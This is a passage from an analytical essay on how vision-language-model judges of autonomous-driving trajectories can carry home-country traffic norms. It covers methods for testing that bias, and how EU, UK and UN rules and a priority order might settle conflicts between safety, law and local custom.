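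The prompt's rule about line colours is more doubtful. It tells the model to assume that yellow lines separate opposing traffic and white lines separate lanes going the same way. In Germany the centre line is normally white, and yellow marks a temporary layout at roadworks. A model that relied on the prompt could mistake a German oncoming lane for a second lane in the car's own direction. It could notice the error from the overhead drawing, where arrows show which way each lane runs.

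Another experiment gives firmer evidence of a mismatch. Sun and colleagues also used DriveJudge to score eight driving models on the test scenes of NAVSIM, the benchmark that uses EPDMS. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 15.8% of those 12,146 scenes came from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left and centre lines are white. Sun and colleagues publish a single DriveJudge prompt and mention no change for Singapore. If they used that prompt throughout, it gave the judge wrong information in about one scene in six.

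Nobody has measured whether the false line did any harm. All eight driving models scored higher with DriveJudge than with EPDMS, but those scores are averages over four cities. DriveJudge's test of path preferences used 862 pairs from the same NAVSIM scenes, and the share from Singapore is unknown. The line might have had little effect, since the model only had to decide which checks were useful.

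### Where the norms come from

A home-country norm can enter a judge through the prompt, pretraining, the set of checks, the human labels or the choice of clips. The prompt is the easiest of these to see and change, but deleting a sentence about US rules from it would not remove norms that came from the other sources.

A judge's checks limit which norms it can apply. DriveJudge leaves out EPDMS's traffic-light check. A path that passes the other seven checks scores 1 regardless of which ones the model marks as useful, so a car could run a red light on an empty street and get a perfect score. Yet one published example of driving that the annotators called unreasonable is a car going straight through a red light. Like EPDMS, DriveJudge has no check for illegally passing a stopped school bus.

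DriveJudge can still excuse a car for waiting by leaving progress out of the score. Suppose time to collision and progress each have a weight of 5, and lane keeping and comfort each have a weight of 2. A car that waits for the bus fails only on progress, so it scores 9/14, or about 0.64, if progress counts and 1 if it doesn't. Leaving progress out is right in Albany, where the law requires the car to wait. In Munich, where cars may pass the bus at walking pace, it would give a full score to a car that holds up traffic unnecessarily. An American default could therefore affect how DriveJudge scores the cautious car without affecting how it scores the reckless one.

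Human labels reflect norms that the annotators may never have put into words. Sun and colleagues asked annotators to decide whether the driving followed "reasonable driving practices", which could mean lawful, usual or safe enough. They do not report where the annotators lived or learned to drive.

The preference pairs, which come from *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier VLM judge that picks the better of two paths, depended on even fewer people. One author labelled all 1,166 test pairs, and the team did not measure whether anyone else would have agreed. In 91.7% of the pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, the label favoured the recorded driver's path. A judge trained to match such labels learns to favour what drivers did in the cities where the footage was shot.

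Those cities have their own driving customs. *NuPlan* (2021), which describes the data behind NAVSIM, mentions that Boston drivers like to double-park and that Pittsburgh has its own custom for who goes first at left turns. A judge could learn to accept Pittsburgh's custom and then apply it in Las Vegas, where other drivers would not expect it.

The choice of clips determines which driving customs appear most often in the judge's training data. By Poh and colleagues' count, Las Vegas supplies 73.9% of NAVSIM's training scenes and Singapore 6.1%. A judge trained on them in those proportions might default to the norms of Las Vegas more than those of the United States. Selecting clips in which people broke a rule skews the data in another way. In a city full of double-parked cars, drivers often leave their lane for a good reason, so the judge may learn to excuse leaving the lane in general.

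### DriveReward's legality label

A judge can also have a "legality" score that follows no particular country's law. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small vision-language model to give a path seven scores, one of them for legality. A larger model, Qwen3.5, made the training labels by looking at the front camera view with the path drawn on it. For legality, it gave 0 if the car ran a red light, 0.5 if the car crossed a solid line, and 1 if it did neither.

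This scale is the same everywhere, although traffic law varies by place. Crossing a single solid white line between lanes is generally discouraged but not forbidden in the United States, while German law forbids it. The scale also has no stated exception for turning on red after a full stop, which is legal in Las Vegas unless a sign forbids it. Qwen3.5 may have allowed for such exceptions on its own, but nobody checked its labels against the traffic laws of the four cities.

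DriveReward matched the legality labels on 97.6% of 5,000 test samples. This measures how well a small model learned the labelling scheme, and a judge could score as high on labels that misstate the law. Few paths in the training data broke either rule, so if the test samples are similar, a model that called every path legal would also score well.

Chen and colleagues then used the marks as a training reward for driving models. In one version, legality has a weight of 2 out of 16, so wrongly giving a lawful turn on red a 0 for legality would reduce an otherwise perfect reward by 0.125. Adding the legality mark and a mark for following directions to a rule-based reward raised the driving score in a simulator from 55.0 to 57.1. The marks influence how the car learns to drive, so a wrong norm in them would too.

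### Do raters from different countries disagree?

British drivers reported more hazards than Chinese drivers did in the earlier hazard tests, which gives some reason to expect that raters from different countries would disagree about safety. However, those drivers were responding to hazards on film, not grading a car's driving.

A developer could measure the disagreement by having a panel from each country label the same clips. Comparing the panels with each other is not enough, because people from the same country disagree too. Let p be the share of one panel that calls a drive reasonable, and q the share of the other. Then:

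- two people from the first panel disagree with probability 2p(1 − p);
- two people from the second disagree with probability 2q(1 − q);
- one person from each disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (p − q)², the disagreement due to the difference between the panels.

Suppose 90% of Texan raters and 60% of German raters approve of a car that passes close to a pedestrian. A Texan and a German then disagree 42% of the time. Two Germans disagree 48% of the time and two Texans 18%, an average of 33%, so only 9 of the 42 points come from the difference between countries. A developer with one annotator cannot do this calculation, and may train a judge on one person's taste and mistake it for a country's norm.

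The panels should also say separately whether the driving was lawful, whether it was usual where they live, and how dangerous it was. If Texans and Germans agree on the danger but not on the law, the judge needs the right statute. If they disagree on the danger, somebody has to choose whose risk norm the judge will apply.

### Choosing scenes for a test

The test needs divergent scenes, which a tester can find by swapping in another country's rules, as Ma and colleagues did. A tester who suspects an American default should swap in only American rules.

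The home rule should be stricter than the local rule in half the scenes and laxer in the other half. The table gives examples for a judge suspected of applying Texas law in Germany.

| What the car does in Germany | Texas rule | German rule | Home rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a stopped school bus at walking pace on an undivided street | Fault | Allowed | Stricter |
| Comes out of a side street on the through driver's right, at a T-junction without signs, and goes first | Fault | Allowed | Stricter |
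| Stays on the through road at the same junction and goes first | Allowed | Fault | Laxer |
| Turns right on red after a full stop, with no green-arrow plate | Allowed | Fault | Laxer |
| Drives on past a pedestrian waiting at the kerb of a marked crossing | Allowed | Fault | Laxer |

The T-junction is especially useful because it gives one scene of each kind from the same piece of road. If the judge misreads the junction, the mistake is likely to affect both scenes.

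The test should also include some scenes where the right answer is the same in both countries, such as a car passing a school bus at 50 km/h, to show how often the judge errs for reasons other than a home-country default. The tester can also ask plain questions about each picture, such as whether the light was red and whether the car stopped, to check whether the judge misread the picture or read it correctly and judged the driving wrongly.

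The test scenes should come from places that are not in the judge's training data. Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. When they retrained three driving models without data from the test locations, the models scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on the same scenes than versions whose training data could have included those locations. These models planned paths rather than judging them, but a judge might also memorise a junction and the verdict that people gave there.

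Local experts, such as driving examiners, should supply the reference answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. For the legal question, they should cite the relevant provision so that others can check it. Each country needs several experts, and if they cannot agree on how the law applies to a scene, that scene is a poor test of the judge's knowledge of the law.

### Naming the right country, the wrong one or none

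The judge should see each scene several times, with only the prompt changed. A comparison of three versions helps to locate the cause of an error:

| No country named | Right country named | Right country and its rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home verdict | Local verdict | Local verdict | The model knows the local rule but assumed the home country |
| Home verdict | Home verdict | Local verdict | The model does not know the local rule, or does not apply it when given only the country's name |
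| Home verdict | Home verdict | Home verdict | Something outweighs the supplied rule, such as training, general caution or a misread scene |

A fourth version should name the wrong country. If a judge shown a street in Munich switches to Texas law when the prompt names Texas, it gives the name more weight than the picture. That would be useful when the operator knows where the car is, but a wrong location tag would then make the judge apply the wrong law.

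Naming a country could also change the verdict for no good reason. To check for this with the turn on red, a tester could name Austria, which forbids the turn by default, as Germany does. The verdict should be the same for both countries.

Each of these versions should be written in at least two languages, because Wang and Suresh found that the language of a prompt can change which country a model assumes. If a German prompt that names no country shifts the verdicts as much as an English prompt that names Germany, the judge is using the language to infer the country. A bilingual reader should check that the translations have the same meaning, since "reasonable", "safe" and "lawful" are easy to confuse in translation.

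Judges also change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to countries. When Song and colleagues swapped the order in which DriveCritic saw two paths, it picked a different path 18% of the time, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. The tester therefore needs to compare the net change from naming a country with the net change from a harmless rewording. Suppose naming Germany moves 25 out of 100 verdicts towards German law and 10 away from it, a net gain of 15 points with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 26. A harmless rewording that moves nine verdicts each way changes about half as many verdicts but has no net effect.

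### Separating home bias from caution

A judge that is cautious in general can look like one that defaults to its home country's rules, and this could have happened in the driving tests. Tests can separate the two by including scenes where the home rule is laxer than the local one as well as scenes where it is stricter.

In an invented example, the home rule is stricter than the local one in 100 German scenes, and the judge's verdict matches the home rule in 80 of them. In another 100, the home rule is laxer, and the verdict matches it in 30.

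| | Judge faults the car | Judge approves |
|---|---|---|
| Home rule stricter | 80 | 20 |
| Home rule laxer | 70 | 30 |

A tester who used only the first 100 scenes would report that the judge follows its home country's rule 80% of the time. Over all 200 scenes, the judge sides with the home rule in 80 + 30 = 110, or 55%, and with the stricter rule, whichever country it comes from, in 80 + 70 = 150, or 75%.

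To split the two effects, let c be the judge's tilt towards finding fault and h its tilt towards the home rule. A judge with neither tilt would find fault half the time in both sets. The simplest model adds the effects:

- Fault rate when the home rule is stricter: 0.5 + c + h = 0.80
- Fault rate when the home rule is laxer: 0.5 + c − h = 0.70

This gives c = 0.25 and h = 0.05. Caution accounts for 25 of the 30 points by which the first set exceeds an even split, and home bias accounts for the other 5.

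This judge is still bad, since it agrees with German law in only 90 of the 200 scenes, which is worse than tossing a coin. But its developer should work mainly on its tendency to disapprove, since only stopping it from applying American rules would probably help little.

The same calculation shows whether naming the country worked. Suppose that with "Germany" in the prompt, the fault rate in the first set falls from 80% to 40%. If the rate in the second set rises from 70% to 90%, h drops to −0.25, and the judge now sides with the home rule in only 25% of scenes. If the second rate instead falls to 30%, h is still 0.05, because the judge has become more lenient overall without favoring German rules any more than before. Someone who tested only school buses would see the same improvement in both cases.

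The two sets need to be about equally alarming. If the stricter set mostly shows children near buses and the laxer set shows empty junctions, a cautious judge will find more fault in the first, and the formula will count the difference as home bias. Pairing scenes from the same junction helps keep the sets comparable. The tester can also score the same verdicts with Chinese or British law as the home standard. If the judge seems equally biased towards three different "homes", it probably has a general habit that happens to match all of them.

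### How many scenes are enough

With 100 scenes in each set, the home bias of five points could easily be chance. If the scenes are independent, the standard error of h is:

½ √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.70 × 0.30/100) ≈ 0.030

The judge sides with the home rule 55% of the time, with a 95% interval (about 1.96 standard errors either way) of 49% to 61%. That includes 50%, the rate for a judge with no home bias. It sides with the stricter rule 75% of the time, with an interval of 69% to 81%, all above 50%, so the judge does favour the stricter rule. The tester would need about 290 scenes in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point home bias.

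Scenes from one drive are not independent, because they share a driver, a street and the weather. Poh and colleagues therefore resample whole drives instead of single scenes when they compute their error bars. With five scenes from each drive and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times what it would be for independent scenes, which widens a margin of error of 6 points to 8. The kinds of scene also matter, because a hundred clips of cars turning on red can show that the judge has the wrong rule for turning on red but are weak evidence about how it applies German law in general.

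None of the DriveJudge, DriveCritic and DriveReward papers reports such a test. Ma and colleagues' benchmark has suitable kinds of scenes, but it had models answer questions rather than score drives.

DriveJudge would be convenient to test first. A tester could run it on NAVSIM's Singapore scenes three times: with the line about US rules in its prompt, with that line removed, and with a correct description of Singapore's rules instead. American scenes would serve as a control, because a model trained with one prompt may do worse with any other. Only scenes in which the car fails at least one of the seven checks would be informative, because a path that passes them all scores 1 under every prompt.

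## What a judge should do when the place is uncertain or norms conflict

A test can show that a judge applies the wrong country's norms, but somebody still has to decide which verdict would be right, which is hard when the car's location is unknown or when the legal, customary and safest actions differ. Regulators have partly settled this for automated vehicles. They wrote their rules for cars and manufacturers rather than for judges, but a judge that penalized cars for obeying those rules would be little help to a developer seeking approval.

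### What regulators require of the car

EU law combines local traffic rules with some duties that are the same in every member state. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles and requires them to "comply with traffic rules of the country of operation". Each member state can still regulate how these vehicles operate in its traffic.

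The common duties include giving the highest priority to protecting human life. If the driving system cannot avoid a risk to somebody's life, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics or value people outside the car less than its passengers. Where no specific traffic rule exists, the regulation also requires vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers to normally keep their combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 metres per second squared.

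The EU's limit on how dangerous an automated car may be depends partly on where it drives. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. If people drive more dangerously in one place, an automated car could be more dangerous there too without its risk counting as unreasonable. Manufacturers must also consider any available data on careful, competent human driving, which may limit this effect.

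The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) treats safety and legality as separate requirements, whereas a single safety score combines them. A car travels "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. It has to do both in the places where it will operate, so it could pass for one city and fail for another. The Act accepts a small risk of an infraction at approval, but a single actual infraction allows the government to suspend the car's authorisation. These provisions were not yet in force in June 2026.

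The Act also calls for safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's June consultation, *Automated Vehicles* (2026), proposes ten. The first is that cars should follow traffic law and the Highway Code. Since the Code contains advice as well as law, speeding past a stopped school bus in Leeds could count against a car even if no specific law forbids it.

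Under the tenth principle, which concerns local practice, any comparison with human drivers should use comparable places and British drivers who are sober and attentive and obey traffic rules. Applied to Japanese crossings in 2018, that filter would have kept only the 8.6% of drivers who stopped for a waiting pedestrian. A judge could learn from the filtered data how a good local driver stops, but it would need the unfiltered data to predict that the next car probably wouldn't stop.

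The United Nations is close to a common standard. In June 2026, its vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). On July 30, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation to the countries in its vehicle-approval agreement. They adopt it automatically unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. Any country that objects will not be bound by the regulation.

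A parallel text covers countries in a separate agreement, including the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each of these countries should start a process to bring some or all of the text into national law. Both texts require a car to obey traffic laws and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

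| Rules | What depends on the place | What is common |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | Traffic rules; the human driving that the car must match | Priority for human life; no weighing of lives by personal characteristics |
| British Act and draft principles | Authorised locations; traffic law and the Highway Code; comparison with law-abiding British drivers | One standard of care across Great Britain |
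| Draft UN regulation | Traffic laws | A "competent and careful" human driver as the comparison |

The UN's common standard still leaves room for national differences. A proposal for official guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, taking account of national circumstances. The proposal favours no single method. The Department for Transport describes one method, which the Dutch vehicle authority is considering for automated lane keeping, that defines the model driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Two countries could use that definition and still end up with different model drivers, because their examiners teach different habits.

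### How driving systems have adapted to new countries

Tesla released its city driving assistance to Chinese customers in February 2025. A month earlier, its chief executive, Elon Musk, had told investors that Chinese bus lanes were among the hardest problems because cars may use them only at certain hours. He also said Tesla was learning from road videos on the internet because it could not take Chinese training footage out of the country.

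Jian and colleagues report that the Chinese trial was linked to repeated violations of lane and signal rules, which exposed drivers to penalty points. Defaulting to home-country norms could have caused these violations, but so could a shortage of Chinese footage or misread signs. Distinguishing between these causes would require violation rates for the same manoeuvres in the United States.

In Europe, the law treats systems like Tesla's as driver assistance and leaves the driver responsible. The UN regulation on such systems, published on EUR-Lex, requires that manoeuvres the system starts itself be designed to follow national traffic rules. It allows for the possibility that a system may not be able to comply fully because the rules vary so much, and leaves the driver to ensure compliance where the system does not.

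The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, doubts that drivers will stay alert enough to supervise assisted driving systems. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* objects to updated rules that let the system overtake without the driver's confirmation. A judge that sees only the car's path would credit the system when an alert driver corrects an illegal manoeuvre, so the judge also needs to know who was in control.

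Waymo began more slowly in Tokyo. In December 2024 it announced that drivers from a local taxi company, Nihon Kotsu, would first drive its cars by hand to map parts of the city. In October 2025 it announced plans to carry passengers in London in 2026. Traffic keeps left in both cities, unlike in Waymo's American markets. Local maps and footage should help, but the announcements gave no offence rates to show how well the cars had adapted. Waymo's trouble with school buses in Austin shows that a company can get local rules wrong even in its own country.

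China has proposed a more direct way to measure compliance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes 398 criteria across 12 driving tasks, which testers check in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. The cars have to follow the same rules as human drivers in the country where they operate. Results from such tests in several countries would show much more about compliance than a list of launches does.

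### Deciding without knowing the place

A developer grading its own recorded drives usually knows where they took place. The EU regulation requires cars to store their coordinates and software version when they record certain events, such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres. The place may still be missing from a clip if someone removed it for privacy or if the clip came from a public dataset.

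Suppose a car approaches a stopped school bus, and the probability that the local law requires it to stop is p. Let failing to stop where required cost 50, and a needless stop cost 1. The average costs are then:

- driving on: 50p
- stopping: 1 × (1 − p)

Stopping is better when 50p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/51 (about 2%). On a fast road, a needless stop might cause a rear-end crash. If that raises the harm of a needless stop to 20, the threshold becomes 20/70, or about 29%. When p is 10%, the car should therefore stop on the quiet street, where the expected harm is 5 for driving on and 0.9 for stopping. It should keep going on the fast road, where the expected harm of stopping is 18.

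The probability p can come from a guess about the place. A clip might show an American road with a raised median, which the judge thinks is 70% likely to be in Texas and 30% likely to be in New York. Only New York requires a stop, so p is 30%. That is just above the threshold for the fast road, so a small error in the guess could change the decision.

The weight given to each outcome matters as much as the probability. Raising the weight on an illegal pass from 50 to 200 lowers the fast-road threshold from 29% to 9%. The choice of weight is a risk norm that the calculation can't supply. The 2% threshold is also hard to use, because a model would have to distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance. If the rule applied in 2 of 100 scenes that the model had rated at 2%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

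A judge that reviews driving afterwards can also ask a person. Suppose the loss is 50 for a wrong approval, 10 for a wrong finding of fault, and 2 for a human check that is always right. If p is the probability that approval would be wrong, the expected loss is 50p for approving the drive and 10 × (1 − p) for faulting it. Asking a person is better when both exceed 2, which happens when p is between 4% and 80%. That range would be narrower if the person sometimes made mistakes.

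The judge should also assess the car's decision separately from its outcome. If a car stopped on the quiet street at a 10% probability and turned out to be in Texas, its decision was reasonable even though the stop was unnecessary. Penalizing that decision in training would teach the car to risk not stopping next time.

### Why a judge cannot always apply the strictest rule

An operator could avoid these calculations by telling the judge to apply the strictest rule of any place where the car could be, if obeying that rule also satisfies the others. For example, a car doing 50 km/h complies with limits of both 50 and 80, and a driver who passes a cyclist at a distance of two metres meets any smaller minimum. The driving assistant DriveMCP relies on this by choosing the lowest speed limit when it is unsure.

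When priority rules conflict, a judge can't resolve the conflict by expecting a car to satisfy both. At an unsigned T-junction with the side street on the right, Texas and German law require different drivers to wait. A car programmed to satisfy both laws would wait on either road, so two such cars meeting there would wait for each other.

Sometimes no action satisfies every rule that might apply. In slow motorway traffic, a driver in the left lane would usually move right for an emergency vehicle in America but must move left in Germany, and staying put would be wrong under both rules.

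Even when a cautious action is available, it has drawbacks that the strictest rule does not account for. The draft UN regulation forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal for guidance clarifying that this ban still allows normal interaction, such as slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn. Stopping when no local rule or hazard requires it would be harder to defend. The Department for Transport also notes that one respondent to an earlier British consultation warned that overly cautious automated cars could provoke aggressive driving by people.

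### What changes at a border

A car may have to respond to a new country's rules before it crosses the border. If the speed limit falls from 80 to 50 km/h at the border, a car braking gently at 2 metres per second squared has to start about 75 metres before it. A judge that applied only the first country's rules up to the border might fault the car for slowing without a reason. The judge should split the recording at the border and apply each country's law to its own part, but also check whether the car prepared for the rules ahead.

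The car may also not be allowed to continue. EU rules require an automated system to recognise the limits of its operating domain, the conditions it is designed for, which can include a geographical area. It must bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches one of these limits. A judge that did not know the domain would fault a car for stopping at a border where the law required it to. The prompt therefore needs to include the car's approved area as well as its location.

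Other road users' habits do not change abruptly at a border. A bridge over the Rhine joins Kehl in Germany to Strasbourg in France, where researchers saw pedestrians cross against the red light far more often than in Nagoya. People who live on one side of the river and work on the other may bring their habits with them. The judge should switch from German to French law on the bridge, but it should change its forecasts of what people will do more gradually and ideally base them on footage of that area.

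Regulators in other countries may also read a judge's verdicts. The British Act allows the government to collect information about a company's automated vehicles to share with a foreign regulator that asks for it. That regulator could still use a verdict that names the law it applied, such as "illegal under section 1174 of New York's traffic law", but not a score of 3 out of 10.

### When law, safety and custom disagree

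Many conflicts between law and safety disappear when the judge distinguishes what the law permits from what it requires. The Texas statute permits a driver to continue past someone waiting at the kerb but does not require it. If that person is a small child chasing a ball, driving past at full speed can be lawful but too dangerous, and the car can slow down without breaking a rule.

Nadiri and colleagues use this distinction in DriveMCP. When the road is too slippery to drive safely at the legal limit, the system gives the driver both the limit and a lower recommended speed, and explains why they differ. It ranks legal compliance first, which doesn't conflict with the recommendation because the lower speed is also legal.

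A real conflict arises when the law forbids the safer action. For example, a child runs into the road, the car is too close to stop, and the only free space is across a solid line in an empty oncoming lane. Swerving would avoid the child but break the rule against crossing the line. The EU regulation lists evasive steering among the emergency manoeuvres a system must be able to perform, and the priority it gives to human life supports swerving here. If a judge gave the swerve a zero for legality and let that zero decide the whole score, it would rate hitting the child above swerving.

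The usual example, a broken-down lorry blocking the lane, is less clear. Waiting behind it is lawful and often safe, so crossing the line to pass mainly saves time. A judge should excuse a breach for safety only if no lawful action would have reduced the danger as much and the breach did not shift the danger to someone else. Otherwise the car needs a legal exception, such as an officer waving it through.

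When local custom contradicts both law and safety, as it did at Japanese crossings, it may affect how a car stops, but it does not excuse failing to stop.

Speeding is a harder case because driving slower than other traffic may also create some danger. On a motorway where most traffic goes 15 km/h over the limit, others will constantly overtake a car that obeys it. The EU regulation requires automated cars to respect speed limits and also to avoid disrupting traffic "in an appropriate safety oriented way". The most natural reading is that the car keeps to the limit and uses the slow lane. A defender of local practice could object that this puts the law ahead of the safety of the people overtaking. Answering that objection would require crash data from that road, to compare the danger of driving slower than others with the danger from the longer stopping distances of faster traffic.

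### What each view would do

The three views of the right standard differ on how to handle uncertainty. A clip with no location might show a car passing a stopped school bus at 6 km/h, two metres away, with no child in the road.

A supporter of a single physical standard could judge the clip at once. With a one-second reaction and firm braking, the car would stop in just under two metres, so the physical risk looks low. The judge would leave legality open and follow safety where the two conflicted. The weakness of this approach is that the local rule can also affect the danger.

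A supporter of local law would have the judge first try to find out where the driving takes place. Until it knows, the judge could give a conditional verdict, such as "illegal in New York, lawful in Germany". If it had to decide immediately, it could use the threshold calculation. When norms conflict, it would allow only the exceptions that the statute or the courts recognise. This makes its verdicts predictable but could leave it without a good answer in an emergency that no legislature foresaw.

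Someone who favours local practice with a common minimum would first check the minimum by asking whether the car could have stopped for a child stepping out. Custom could then help decide whether others expected the car to pass. If the place were unknown, the judge would have no custom that could excuse the car's driving. If custom conflicted with a protective rule, it could influence how the car followed the rule but could not cancel it.

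### One score or three reports

A judge can report local practice separately from physical risk and legality. The invented example below shows what a single score would hide. That score is 50% physical safety, 30% legality and 20% local practice.

| What the car does | Physical safety | Legality | Local practice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creeps past a stopped school bus in Albany, with no child in the road | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
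| Passes a cyclist at 80 km/h with one metre to spare, where the minimum is three feet | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The totals are equal, but the first car needs the correct rule and the second needs to leave more room. Training on the total would also let a car make up for extra danger by being more lawful or more conventional.

Weights and costs can have effects that their designers did not intend. DriveMCP uses a formula to decide whether to warn the driver or intervene. With the constants that Nadiri and colleagues publish, the system intervenes only if its risk score is above 1.875, but the highest possible score is 1, so it could never intervene. Yet they describe interventions in their simulations, which means the published constants or formula must differ from what they ran. An outsider can find this kind of mistake in a written formula, but not in a VLM that has learned its priorities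 from labels.

Reinforcement learning still needs a way to turn the reports into one choice. A developer could use an order of priority instead of a weighted total:

1. Reject every path whose physical risk is above a fixed ceiling. If none is below it, take the least dangerous.
2. Of the remaining paths, reject the illegal ones, unless that would leave none.
3. Choose the path that best fits local practice and makes reasonable progress.

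Under this order, the car stops for the bus in Albany and passes it at walking pace in Munich. It swerves across the solid line when that is the only way to keep the danger to the child below the ceiling. It stops at the Japanese crossing, and the third step favours braking early.

The first step has to use a ceiling on risk. If it kept only the safest path, the car would rarely move, since parking is safer than driving. But with a ceiling, the judge would reject a lawful path just above it in favour of an illegal path just below it. A developer could soften this cutoff by requiring an illegal path to be much safer than the best lawful one. The second step also needs some grading of violations, because touching a solid line is much less serious than running a red light, though both are illegal.

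### Who should set the order

Someone will decide which norms take priority, whether or not they publish the order. DriveCombo's order came from Chinese traffic law, and DriveJudge's annotators set one implicitly each time they judged it reasonable to break a rule. The people who share the road with the cars had no say in either case.

Developers know best what their systems can do, and they can change an order within days. But they gain from faster trips, while pedestrians bear much of the extra risk. The UN approach gives manufacturers a large role because they prepare the safety case, a structured argument that their system is safe enough. According to committee records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on such evidence, and on monitoring cars in use, than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An authority reviews the safety case, but two companies'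 cars could still follow different priorities on the same street.

Legislatures have a better claim to set the risk ceiling and decide whether it ranks above or below the law. The British Act offers a workable procedure. The government must consult businesses, road users and road-safety groups on its safety principles, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first version. But the ten draft principles are unranked considerations, so a judge could not use them to choose between predictable driving and obeying the Highway Code when the two require different actions.

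It would be sensible for public authorities to set the ceiling and the order, engineers to measure risk, and people who observe the local roads to describe local practice. The model would then apply the order without inventing one. If a legislature later changed the order, the operator could recompute old scores from the three reports. If it had kept only a single score for each drive, it would have to judge every drive again.
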